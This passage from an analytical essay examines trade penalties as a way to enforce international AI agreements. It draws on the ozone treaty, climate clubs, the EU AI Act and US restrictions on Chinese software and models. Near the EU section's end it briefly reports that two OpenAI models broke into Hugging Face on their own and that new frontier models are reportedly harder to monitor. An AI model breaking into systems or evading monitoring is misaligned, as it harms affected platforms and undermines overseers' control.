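- refrigerators, other air conditioners and heat pumps
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastics

The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of the listed goods from non-members. Members never drew up lists for the chemicals that later amendments added. Those chemicals were due to be phased out before a ban could start, and by then the main producers had joined the treaty.

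Members also had to discourage exports that would give non-members technology for making or using the chemicals, and to stop subsidising or insuring sales of equipment for making them. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives was exempt.

As in the IAIO proposal, national governments impose the penalty under their own laws. In the United States, for example, an Environmental Protection Agency regulation (EPA, 1993) banned certain trade with states that neither belonged to the treaty nor complied with it.

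Members that break the treaty's rules face much milder treatment than non-members. A committee of ten members examines each case and recommends steps to the full meeting. In 1997 the meeting considered Latvia, Lithuania and Russia, which had all missed their targets, and concluded mainly that they should receive international help. It also rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system, but agreed that a member still making a chemical after its deadline could not export used or recycled stocks of it. A government could therefore avoid most of the trade penalty by joining, even if it then missed its targets. That may be tolerable when a member closes a chemical plant a few years late, but it would be a serious weakness in a treaty meant to stop a member from training a dangerous model.

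### Goods made with a banned chemical

Article 4 also addressed goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. In the late 1980s these ranged from electronics to flash-frozen food. A factory might clean circuit boards with a CFC solvent and ship a radio with no CFCs in it. Members had five years to decide whether it was feasible to ban or restrict such imports from non-members. Some members did not want to wait, and UNEP's *Final Report* records a proposal to an early working group to write a prohibition into the treaty.

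The proposed ban on products made with the chemicals is the closest precedent for banning goods made with uncertified AI, and the members decided against it. In 1993, their technology and economics panel found that laboratories could detect traces of the chemicals in some products, though at very high cost, while solvents used on electronics left nothing to detect. The range of products was also huge, and each contained or had required only a very small amount. The panel concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed any benefit to the ozone layer. The members accepted this in Bangkok in November 1993. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they stated that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to review the matter at regular intervals.

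They reached a similar conclusion about methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers and shippers use to fumigate soil and crops. It is practically impossible to verify whether someone fumigated a shipment of grain with it. In 1997 the members banned trade with non-members in methyl bromide itself, but not in crops fumigated with it.

All of the panel's reasons apply to AI, and most apply more strongly. A product made with a model's help contains no trace of the model, and the range of affected goods is wider. For most of those goods, the ban would deprive the uncertified developer of only a few dollars in fees. An importer could ask the manufacturer to declare what AI it had used, but a customs service could rarely prove a declaration false. A rule about how a good was made, rather than what it contains, can also conflict with world trade law.

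The six-item list is a better precedent. Its AI equivalent would cover products that contain an uncertified model or depend on one to run, such as a car's driving software or an accounting program that sends queries to the model. An inspector can examine the software or its network traffic. The list would leave out anything merely designed or planned with the model's help, so the 2023 proposal would have to drop its broad supply-chain rule.

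The abandoned ban may still have helped as a threat. South Korea raised its own output of ozone-depleting chemicals from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and under the treaty it risked losing access to American and European buyers. It joined in 1992. A year later the panel found that nobody could detect CFC solvents in electronics, which means much of the trade Korea feared losing was probably never at risk. Governments considering an AI treaty could look up that result, and the same threat would then be less convincing.

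### Outsiders that follow the rules

A state can avoid the trade ban without joining the treaty. Under paragraph 8 of Article 4, members may trade with a non-member if a meeting of the members determines that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and has submitted data to prove it. The original clause covered only imports, but the current text, published in UNEP's *Article 4*, also covers exports. The non-member must comply with Article 4 itself, so it must also refuse to trade with states that don't comply.

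The clause makes the penalty depend on a state's conduct rather than its membership. This could be useful for AI, because China might refuse to join an organisation founded by the United States, or the United States one founded by China, yet be willing to meet the same standard under its own law. But compliance would be harder to prove than under the ozone treaty, where a non-member could do so mainly by reporting the tonnes it produced, imported and exported. A state outside an AI agreement would have to let foreigners audit its regulator or inspect its data centres, and a government that refused to join because it feared espionage would probably refuse that too.

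Once most members have agreed to control an additional chemical, the treaty treats those that have not accepted the change as non-members for that chemical only. By 1997, 163 states had ratified the treaty, 116 its 1990 amendment and 72 its 1992 amendment. For chemicals already on the list, members can tighten the schedule without new ratification, by a decision that binds all of them six months later. Because compute thresholds go out of date quickly, an AI treaty could update them in the same way and require fresh consent only for new kinds of obligation.

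### How a trade ban can create a tipping point

The economist Scott Barrett has argued since the 1990s that the trade ban changed countries' incentives to join the treaty. Without a ban, a country does better by staying out, however many others join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes the choice under a ban as a coordination game, in which every state wants to join once membership passes a tipping point and none does before then.

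Suppose ten equal states are considering a treaty. A state that joins loses 3 units, after subtracting the benefit it gets from its own compliance. Each state also gains when others join, but it does so whether or not it joins itself, so this gain doesn't affect its choice. The treaty bans trade between members and non-members, and each state loses 1 unit for every state the ban stops it from trading with.

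Suppose *k* of the other nine states have joined. If the remaining state joins, it pays 3 and loses its trade with the 9 − *k* states outside, for a total of 12 − *k*. If it stays out, it loses its trade with the *k* members, for a total of *k*. It therefore joins when *k* > 12 − *k*, or *k* > 6.

| Other states inside (*k*) | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
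| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

If six other states have joined, a state is indifferent between joining and staying out, and if seven or more have, it joins. The situation is therefore stable when no state has joined and when every state has. The first state to join would lose 12 units, while a state that left after all had joined would save 3 and lose 9. Once every state has joined, the ban causes no losses because there are no non-members left to exclude.

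The payoffs don't guarantee that the states reach the better outcome. A state that doesn't know how many others will join might treat every number from zero to nine as equally likely. It would then expect to lose 7.5 units on average by joining and 4.5 by staying out, so it would stay out. For this reason, Barrett and Dannenberg call linking trade to a public good risky.

One remedy is for the treaty to take effect only once enough states have signed. If the minimum is eight, a state that signs early risks nothing, and each of the eight has seven trading partners in the treaty when the ban begins. The other two states then have eight trading partners in it, so they do better by joining. Barrett and Dannenberg say the ozone treaty used such a minimum. They also cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that adoption by some countries led others to adopt the treaty, as the theory predicts.

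They tested the idea in a laboratory, with players who voted on whether to link trade to a public good. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if a majority large enough to pass the tipping point voted for it. Players attempted the link more often in the first version but failed to coordinate more often, and they did better overall in the second. This is an argument for the IAIO to combine the strong form, in which members must restrict trade to keep their certificates, with a high threshold for starting.

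In this example, a state that would lose more than 9 units by joining would stay out even if all nine others were inside. A state with little trade to lose may also stay out. A country with a large home market, for instance, might lose only 0.2 units for each member it cannot trade with. With all nine others inside, it would lose 1.8 units by staying out and 3 by joining. A ban that brings in every small exporter can therefore still fail to bring in the United States or China.

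### Tariffs on everyone outside the club

Climate change has the same free-rider problem on a larger scale. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used a computer model to test whether trade penalties could solve it. Members of his hypothetical club make emitting carbon cost at least an agreed amount per tonne, and they put a uniform tariff on all goods from countries that don't join.

The model divides the world into 15 regions and assumes that each pursues its own economic interest. Nordhaus tested every combination of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25 a tonne, all or nearly all joined once the tariff reached 2 per cent. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent or more secured over 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, the club achieved little except at the highest tariff.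 Nordhaus also ran the model starting with a club of the rich countries that had accepted emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without trade penalties. That club fell apart every time.

The $100 club fails because cutting emissions becomes more expensive as the carbon price rises, while the trade penalty stays the same. An AI treaty would face the same limit. A modest penalty might persuade a government to require security and testing, which cost its firms relatively little, but probably not to stop developing frontier models for decades, as MIRI's draft agreement would require.

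Nordhaus's tariff also gives countries a stronger reason to join than a ban on AI products would, because members earn money from a tariff and nothing from a ban. In his example, the United States decides whether to join the other high-income countries in a club with a $25 carbon price. With no tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it earns by charging the tariff to others, and the other $15.6 billion comes from not having to pay it. Without the $36.7 billion, the United States would still join, but its advantage from joining would shrink from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion.

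The tariff also applies to everything a country exports. Nordhaus found that duties based on the carbon content of each import did little to make countries join, because much of what pollutes is never exported. The United States, for example, exported less than 1 per cent of its electricity. A country that uses its AI mostly at home would also lose little from a ban on AI exports. A tariff on all its goods would put more pressure on it. Customs officers would need to know only where each good came from, not how it was made. But the tariff would also penalise farmers and toy makers for their government's policy on AI.

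Such a tariff would probably provoke retaliation. Nordhaus assumes that governments would first amend trade law to permit the penalty and forbid outsiders to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that countries avoid raising tariffs mainly because they expect retaliation, so a promise not to retaliate is not credible. In their model, the link to trade is more likely to achieve nothing when retaliation is allowed. Nordhaus offers his results as an extended example, not a proposal, and warns of the danger to open trade.

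### What the record of other treaties adds

In support of trade penalties, Trager and colleagues cite *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 best. Trade and finance were the only policy areas where treaties consistently succeeded.

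That finding concerns treaties about trade and finance, such as agreements to lower tariffs, so it does not show that adding a trade penalty makes a treaty about something else work. Tariff agreements are also easier to enforce, because a country harmed by a broken promise can raise its own tariffs in return, and no one else needs to act. If a country releases CFCs or a dangerous model, its neighbours cannot sensibly punish it by doing the same.

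The review's more relevant finding is that enforcement is the one design choice that might improve treaties on subjects such as the environment and security. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, recommend enforcement mechanisms to policymakers on this basis. But the category is broad. The plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, gave legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples. A positive result for the whole category is weak evidence about import bans in particular. The ozone treaty is therefore better evidence for an AI trade penalty than the review, because the treaty used such a penalty for a purpose other than trade.

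### Other reasons the ozone treaty succeeded

The treaty's success is in little doubt. By 1993 world production and consumption of CFCs and halons had fallen by about 60 per cent. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that people credit the treaty with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer. Brack, in a 1996 book on the treaty's trade provisions, concluded that they contributed significantly to attracting members. But the OECD considers it impossible to separate the effect of the trade provisions from that of the treaty's other features.

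One of these was that substitutes turned out to be cheap. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in 1986 that alternatives could be on sale in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Industry had expected the change to be slow and costly, but often it was neither. Some electronics firms switched to water or citric acid for cleaning, and Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. In the example of ten states, cheaper substitutes reduce the cost of joining. If that cost falls from 3 to 1, the tipping point also falls, and a state joins once six others have joined.

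Whether a banned AI model has a substitute depends on what the treaty forbids. Under the IAIO proposal or Belfield's, a buyer who loses access to an uncertified model can switch to a certified one that does much the same work, and the extra cost is that of meeting the standard. MIRI's draft would ban the more capable models altogether, with nothing to replace them.

Rich countries also made and used most of the chemicals. In 1986 the United States and the European Community together consumed about 707,000 tonnes of the main CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, compared with 49,000 in China and India. The biggest consumers could therefore make most of the early cuts themselves. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. AI is similar in that very few companies can make leading chips. But the two main AI powers are rivals, and a ban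 run by one would need to work against the other. Open-weight models weaken the comparison further, because developers can copy them without the kind of factory needed to make CFCs.

Payments to poorer countries are probably the strongest rival explanation for why countries joined. The trade ban was in the treaty from the start, yet very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990. India and China, which had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, said they would not join without money. In 1990 members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to be added when India and China joined. Membership then grew quickly, and by 1997 only 24 states, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside. According to the OECD, the fund brought in the two largest countries, and the trade ban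 then made staying out unattractive for almost everyone else.

South Korea is the best evidence that the ban mattered too, since it first estimated its costs at far more than it could expect from the fund. But Korea also had other reasons to join, including a ten-year grace period and access to new technology. Membership did not bring quick cuts in developing countries. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption rose by 15 per cent in Korea, 95 per cent in China and 193 per cent in India, and the treaty allowed these increases.

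The grace period also helped smugglers. Developing countries could still make and import CFCs, and trade in recycled stocks remained legal, so smugglers could pass off new chemicals as recycled or claim that they were in transit. The OECD cites an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year in the mid-1990s, much of it supplying owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners in rich countries. An AI treaty that exempted second-hand chips, or gave poorer countries looser limits, would give smugglers similar ways to disguise illegal shipments.

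An AI fund could pay for regulators and auditors in poorer countries, but governments that want universal access to AI would probably ask for computing power as well, which would be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, the ozone fund's first $240 million would buy fewer than 8,000 H100s, without allowing for inflation. Members could instead offer access to their own data centres, which would cost less than giving chips away and let members monitor how the computing power was used. Money would do much less to persuade the United States or China to join, because both can pay for their own regulators and want an advantage over each other that no fund could replace.

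## The EU AI Act as a condition of market access

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to individual suppliers, whereas the ozone treaty's trade ban applied to whole countries. A company that wants to sell AI in the EU's 27 member states has to meet the Act's rules whether its home government has strict AI laws or none. The Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

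### Which foreign suppliers the Act covers

The *EU AI Act* (2024, archived by AGORA) covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2). A provider is a company that develops the AI, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, even for free.

The Act also covers some foreign companies that sell no AI in the EU. Suppose a bank in Lyon hires an agency in Toronto to rank job applicants, and the agency runs its software in Canada and emails back a list. No AI system has entered the EU, but the Act still applies because the bank uses the output there. *Recital 22* of the Act's preamble explains that companies could otherwise avoid the rules by sending the work abroad. The recital is slightly narrower than the article it explains, since it refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU. If a Canadian client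 forwarded the agency's list to Lyon without the agency's knowledge, the article's wording would cover the agency, but the recital's might not.

Members of the ozone treaty considered a similar ban, on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided against it. The EU would have the same trouble with detection. A French regulator could not tell from a ranked list of names which software produced it, and would depend on the bank or agency to say.

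The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market. A foreign laboratory that trains a dangerous model but offers nothing in Europe is therefore largely outside the Act's scope.

### A foreign hiring program, from design to sale

Suppose the software's developer, also in Toronto, decides to sell it to European employers in 2028, after the rules for such systems have taken effect. During design, the company has to manage the risks, use suitable training data, make the software keep logs and document how it works. It then carries out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets these requirements. For hiring software, the company does this itself, without an outside examiner. It signs a declaration that makes it responsible for compliance and adds a CE mark, the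 label also used on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU, which can be digital for software.

Before the first sale, the company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, and either the company or the representative must register the software in an EU database. The representative keeps the documents for ten years and answers regulators' questions. If it has reason to think the company is breaking the rules, it must stop representing the company and tell the regulator.

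If a French firm brings the software to market under the Toronto company's name, that firm is the importer. It must check that:

- the company has carried out the assessment
- the technical documentation exists
- the software has its CE mark, declaration and instructions
- the company has appointed a representative

The importer does not have to test the software, but it must hold back a system if it has good reason to think the system breaks the rules or the papers are false. If the French firm sells the software under its own name, it takes on the provider's duties. If the Toronto company sells subscriptions through its own website, there may be no importer.

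Other kinds of AI follow different routes:

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it before sale | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed high-risk uses | The supplier | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The supplier, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The supplier or a notified body, depending on the product's own safety law | 2 August 2028 |
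| General-purpose models | No outside body | Began on 2 August 2025 |

A notified body is an independent testing organisation that a member state has approved. Its certificates last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for biometric systems. If a supplier makes a substantial change that it did not plan for in the original assessment, the system needs a new assessment. Suppliers can generally choose any notified body, so they have a reason to look for a lenient one. To limit this, the Act lets the Commission and other member states object before a new body starts work, and notified bodies must tell one another which certificates they have refused.

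For most high-risk software, though, suppliers certify their own compliance. Cihon and colleagues warned that holders may display a certificate without doing what it requires, and this is easier when the holder also issues it. Enforcement therefore relies on inspections after the sale, when regulators can ask for the documents and logs and have a bad system withdrawn. The Commission may later require outside assessment for more uses, but it has to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to carry it out.

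### A foreign general-purpose model

A company in San Francisco that trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has fewer steps to complete before release. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses "systemic risk". The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

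Like the Toronto company, the model's developer needs a representative in the EU and has to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because of the systemic risk, it also has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The model doesn't need a CE mark or approval from a notified body. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act also has no importer or distributor roles for general-purpose models. The developer can release the model in Europe once it is satisfied that it has complied.

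Most of the Commission's powers apply after a model is on the market. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

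Removal from the EU market could cost a developer much more than a fine. A developer with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €600 million. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, losing that market would cost it €4 billion every year. But removal would also hurt European companies that had built products on the model, and they would lobby against it. Removal would have less effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

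Under the EU's rules, a model can enter the market first, and the Commission then has to justify removing it. The 2023 proposal for an IAIO would instead keep out products from an uncertified country until that country's government passes an audit.

### Whose certificates count

Notified bodies must normally be based in a member state. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a testing body elsewhere can do the same work only if the EU has an agreement with its country and the body meets the requirements for European bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Accepting one another's test results in this way is called mutual recognition. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, links the policy to the EU's commitments under a WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade.

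Suppose the EU had such an agreement with Canada. A Canadian maker of face-recognition software could have a Canadian laboratory test its product against the EU's rules, and would not have to pay for a second assessment in Europe. The agreement would make compliance cheaper to prove without changing the rules. The laboratory would certify one product, not judge whether Canada regulates AI well. Under jurisdictional certification, by contrast, an auditor who approved Canada's laws and regulator would open the market to every Canadian developer.

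The EU certifies countries under its data-protection law. The Commission can decide that a country protects personal data adequately, as it has for Japan and South Korea, and companies can then send data there without extra safeguards. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure. If Canada copied the Act word for word, a Canadian supplier would still have to complete every step the Act requires, although it would probably find them easier. The Act therefore gives foreign governments much less reason to reform than an IAIO would.

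### What applies in December 2026

Most rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved them to the dates in the table. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review.

The amending law gives two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. Gao cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight member states had named their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

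These delays could make each other worse. Without official standards, a supplier of biometric systems has to use a notified body instead of assessing its own product. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, more suppliers will need outside assessment when few bodies may be ready to provide it. The amending law offers some relief for regulated products by letting organisations that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, as long as they apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

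The amending law also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing some high-risk systems before sale. These are systems that need an outside examiner and either run on the supplier's own general-purpose model or form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission must have notified bodies do the testing on its behalf. An American developer selling face recognition built on its own model would deal with the Commission rather than a national authority of its choice.

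The law also leaves a way to avoid assessment for years. If a company lawfully sells a single unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without a certificate until it significantly changes the design. A foreign supplier could therefore make one sale in November 2027 and keep its product on the market. This will probably matter less for software that changes often. Suppliers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

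For now, an employer in the EU can buy foreign hiring software that has no CE mark. The importer's duties have not started either, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*. The parts of the Act already in force include the bans, the rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI, and the duties for general-purpose models. A new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. It also covers general-purpose image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against producing such images.

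The Commission sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers over models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, whose company represents foreign developers in the EU, describes the Commission's earlier approach as very cooperative.

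Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not fined a developer or removed a model by early December.

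One reason for caution may be a lack of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removals and fines. FATF found a similar gap between laws and results in its reviews.

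### Whether access to Europe changes what firms do

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

The signatures show that most large American developers wanted to stay on good terms with the Commission, but they are weaker evidence that those developers changed their conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published their own plans for managing severe risks by the middle of 2024, before the code existed. Meta didn't lose access to the market by refusing to sign, because developers can show compliance in other ways. To measure the Act's effect, researchers would need to find tests or security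 measures that a developer would not have adopted without the code.

More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Gao. OpenAI, one of the signatories, has extended its hidden markers to audio. Labelling may spread beyond Europe more easily than other duties, because a company that has built the feature for one market can add it everywhere at little extra cost. Once a company publishes a summary of its training data, people outside Europe can read it too. But a company can limit a costly duty, such as an outside assessment, to the version it sells in Europe.

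Companies can also respond by keeping products out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could interpret images, and Apple postponed several AI features there until the following year. Both companies were mainly concerned with other EU laws, although the cases are often cited against the AI Act. Meta's dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, and Apple blamed the rules on competition in digital markets. The cases still show that a large company may give up European sales for a time instead of changing its product.

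Some governments have passed or proposed similar laws. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI and makes large foreign suppliers appoint a local representative, but its maximum fine is only about $20,000. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk categories like the EU's in December 2024. Legislators in both countries knew the EU's text, but they also had their own reasons to regulate, so the resemblance doesn't show that access to the European market was the cause. That explanation is less likely because the Act doesn't certify countries, so neither government would gain easier access for its firms by passing a similar law.

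The Act had required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, even though the company had signed the code. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The case suggests that the duty was not enough without enforcement. It is little evidence of what fines might achieve, because the Commission could not yet enforce the rules at the time.

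### American objections and the EU's reply

American officials and technology companies complain that the rules fall mostly on American companies and also slow innovation. The 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold applies regardless of nationality, but American developers train many of the models above it, so they must spend money on documents, lawyers and tests that smaller European competitors can avoid.

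The US government has backed these objections with threats. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance warned European governments against excessive regulation of AI. That April, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice. In August President Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. In December the US trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named Mistral, the French AI developer, among the possible targets. Much of this pressure concerned digital taxes and the EU's rules for online platforms, but the US government can use one tariff threat to oppose several laws at once.

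The Commission answered that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate and that its laws treat all companies alike. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued in the autumn of 2026 that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She said the EU would keep enforcing its rules (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The evidence is mixed on whether the July 2026 delay was a concession to Washington. In July 2025, more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the missing standards were a real obstacle. The delay also didn't change the enforcement date for the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to the large American developers. If the EU had mainly wanted to satisfy the United States, it would probably have postponed those rules first.

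American pressure may have more effect on how the Commission uses its powers. An order to remove a leading American model could lead the United States to impose tariffs on European cars or medicines, whose makers have nothing to do with AI. The EU is better placed than a group of separate states to overcome the free-rider problem, because the Commission can act for all 27 countries. But European governments would still face retaliation, and they could press the Commission to accept a fine or a promise to do better instead.

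The EU is also looking for partners and has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to talk with American legislators about global rules, but she expected this to be slow.

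## American bans on foreign car software and the dispute over Chinese AI models

The EU's AI Act applies to suppliers from any country, whereas the United States bars car software from companies with certain links to China or Russia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out this rule in January 2025 in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*. The rule is a working example of a country excluding goods because of the software inside them, as members of an IAIO would have to do with uncertified AI.

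### Which cars the rule keeps out

The rule covers two systems in new passenger vehicles. One is the equipment for radio communication, including mobile-phone, wifi and Bluetooth links. The other is automated driving. eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) defines this as performing the entire driving task on a sustained basis, so a lane-keeping aid that needs an attentive driver falls outside that part of the rule.

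A supplier counts as Chinese or Russian if it has its headquarters or legal seat in either country, or if a Chinese or Russian owner controls it. An owner can have control with a dominant minority of the votes, so the ban could cover a Swedish supplier with a large Chinese shareholder. A supplier does not count as Chinese or Russian solely because of its programmers' nationality.

The software ban began with model year 2027 cars, and DLA Piper (2026) gives 17 March 2026 as the start of compliance. The ban on radio hardware begins with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year. BIS explains that, from model year 2027, car makers with close enough ties to China or Russia may not sell new cars containing these systems, even if they build the cars in the United States.

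At least 60 days before importing or selling the first car of a model year, the manufacturer must file a declaration of conformity with BIS. In it, the manufacturer identifies the cars and certifies that no Chinese or Russian company designed, developed, made or supplied the covered software. A company officer or authorised employee signs the declaration, and a knowingly false statement is a crime.

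The manufacturer must also investigate its supply chain and make sure someone keeps the evidence. The evidence can be a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and their origins. At a minimum, the records must give the author, supplier, component name and date of every proprietary addition to the software. A supplier that wants to protect trade secrets can send its documents directly to BIS. If the manufacturer later discovers that its declaration was misleading about the source of the software, it has 60 days to correct the declaration. This duty lasts ten years.

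Nobody has to inspect the code before the car goes on sale. BIS can ask for the records, but it relies mainly on the manufacturer's assurance that it has complied, as the EU does with suppliers of most high-risk AI. The ban also applies only to a manufacturer that knew about the software, had reason to know, or deliberately avoided finding out. A manufacturer can therefore sell a car containing banned software without breaking the rule if a supplier several contracts away lies convincingly.

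Cars suit this method well. Relatively few companies make them, every car has an identification number, and manufacturers choose their suppliers long before production starts. BIS also exempted some of the software that would be hardest to trace. The rule does not cover components from before 17 March 2026 that no Chinese or Russian company has worked on since. It also exempts open-source software unless a company has altered it for its own product and kept the changes private.

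A downloaded AI model does not fit the open-source exemption well, because the exemption requires human-readable source code and a model's weights are not human-readable. Even if the weights qualified, a company that adapted a Chinese open-weight model for its self-driving cars and kept the result private would probably lose the exemption.

### Bans on government use of Chinese models

Most restrictions on AI models themselves concern what governments use and buy. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled American ones. Within weeks, Australia and Taiwan had told government bodies not to use its products. According to Farrell's *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (2026), the US Commerce Department and New York State banned DeepSeek from government devices. Farrell also mentions a US Navy order, but TechSpot's *US bans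 DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* notes that the Navy was restating a policy on all public chatbots, including ChatGPT.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in an order dated 24 July 2026 but made public only in October. The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, as well as other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception. The order does not cover national security systems, but a December 2025 law already restricted DeepSeek in some of them.

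Most of the dangers that DHS lists come from DeepSeek's own app and its servers in China, where the authorities could obtain whatever American officials type. That danger largely disappears if an American company runs a downloaded copy of the model on its own machines. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses, which is a better reason to ban products that merely contain a DeepSeek model. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies may struggle to find those products. Private use of DeepSeek remains legal.

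Congress was considering wider bans in late 2026, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two of them. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on such models. A clause in the Senate's annual defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and names ten developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. It also covers "derivative models", which get a substantial part of their weights or training from a banned model. The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), but the clause had not become law by early December.

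These measures would still let private companies use Chinese models for private customers. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, but Congress has not passed it.

### The blacklist and the proposal for disclosure

Some officials wanted to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist of foreign organisations that Americans generally need a licence to supply. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The Miami Herald reported that the United States had posted no additions to the list since October 2025.

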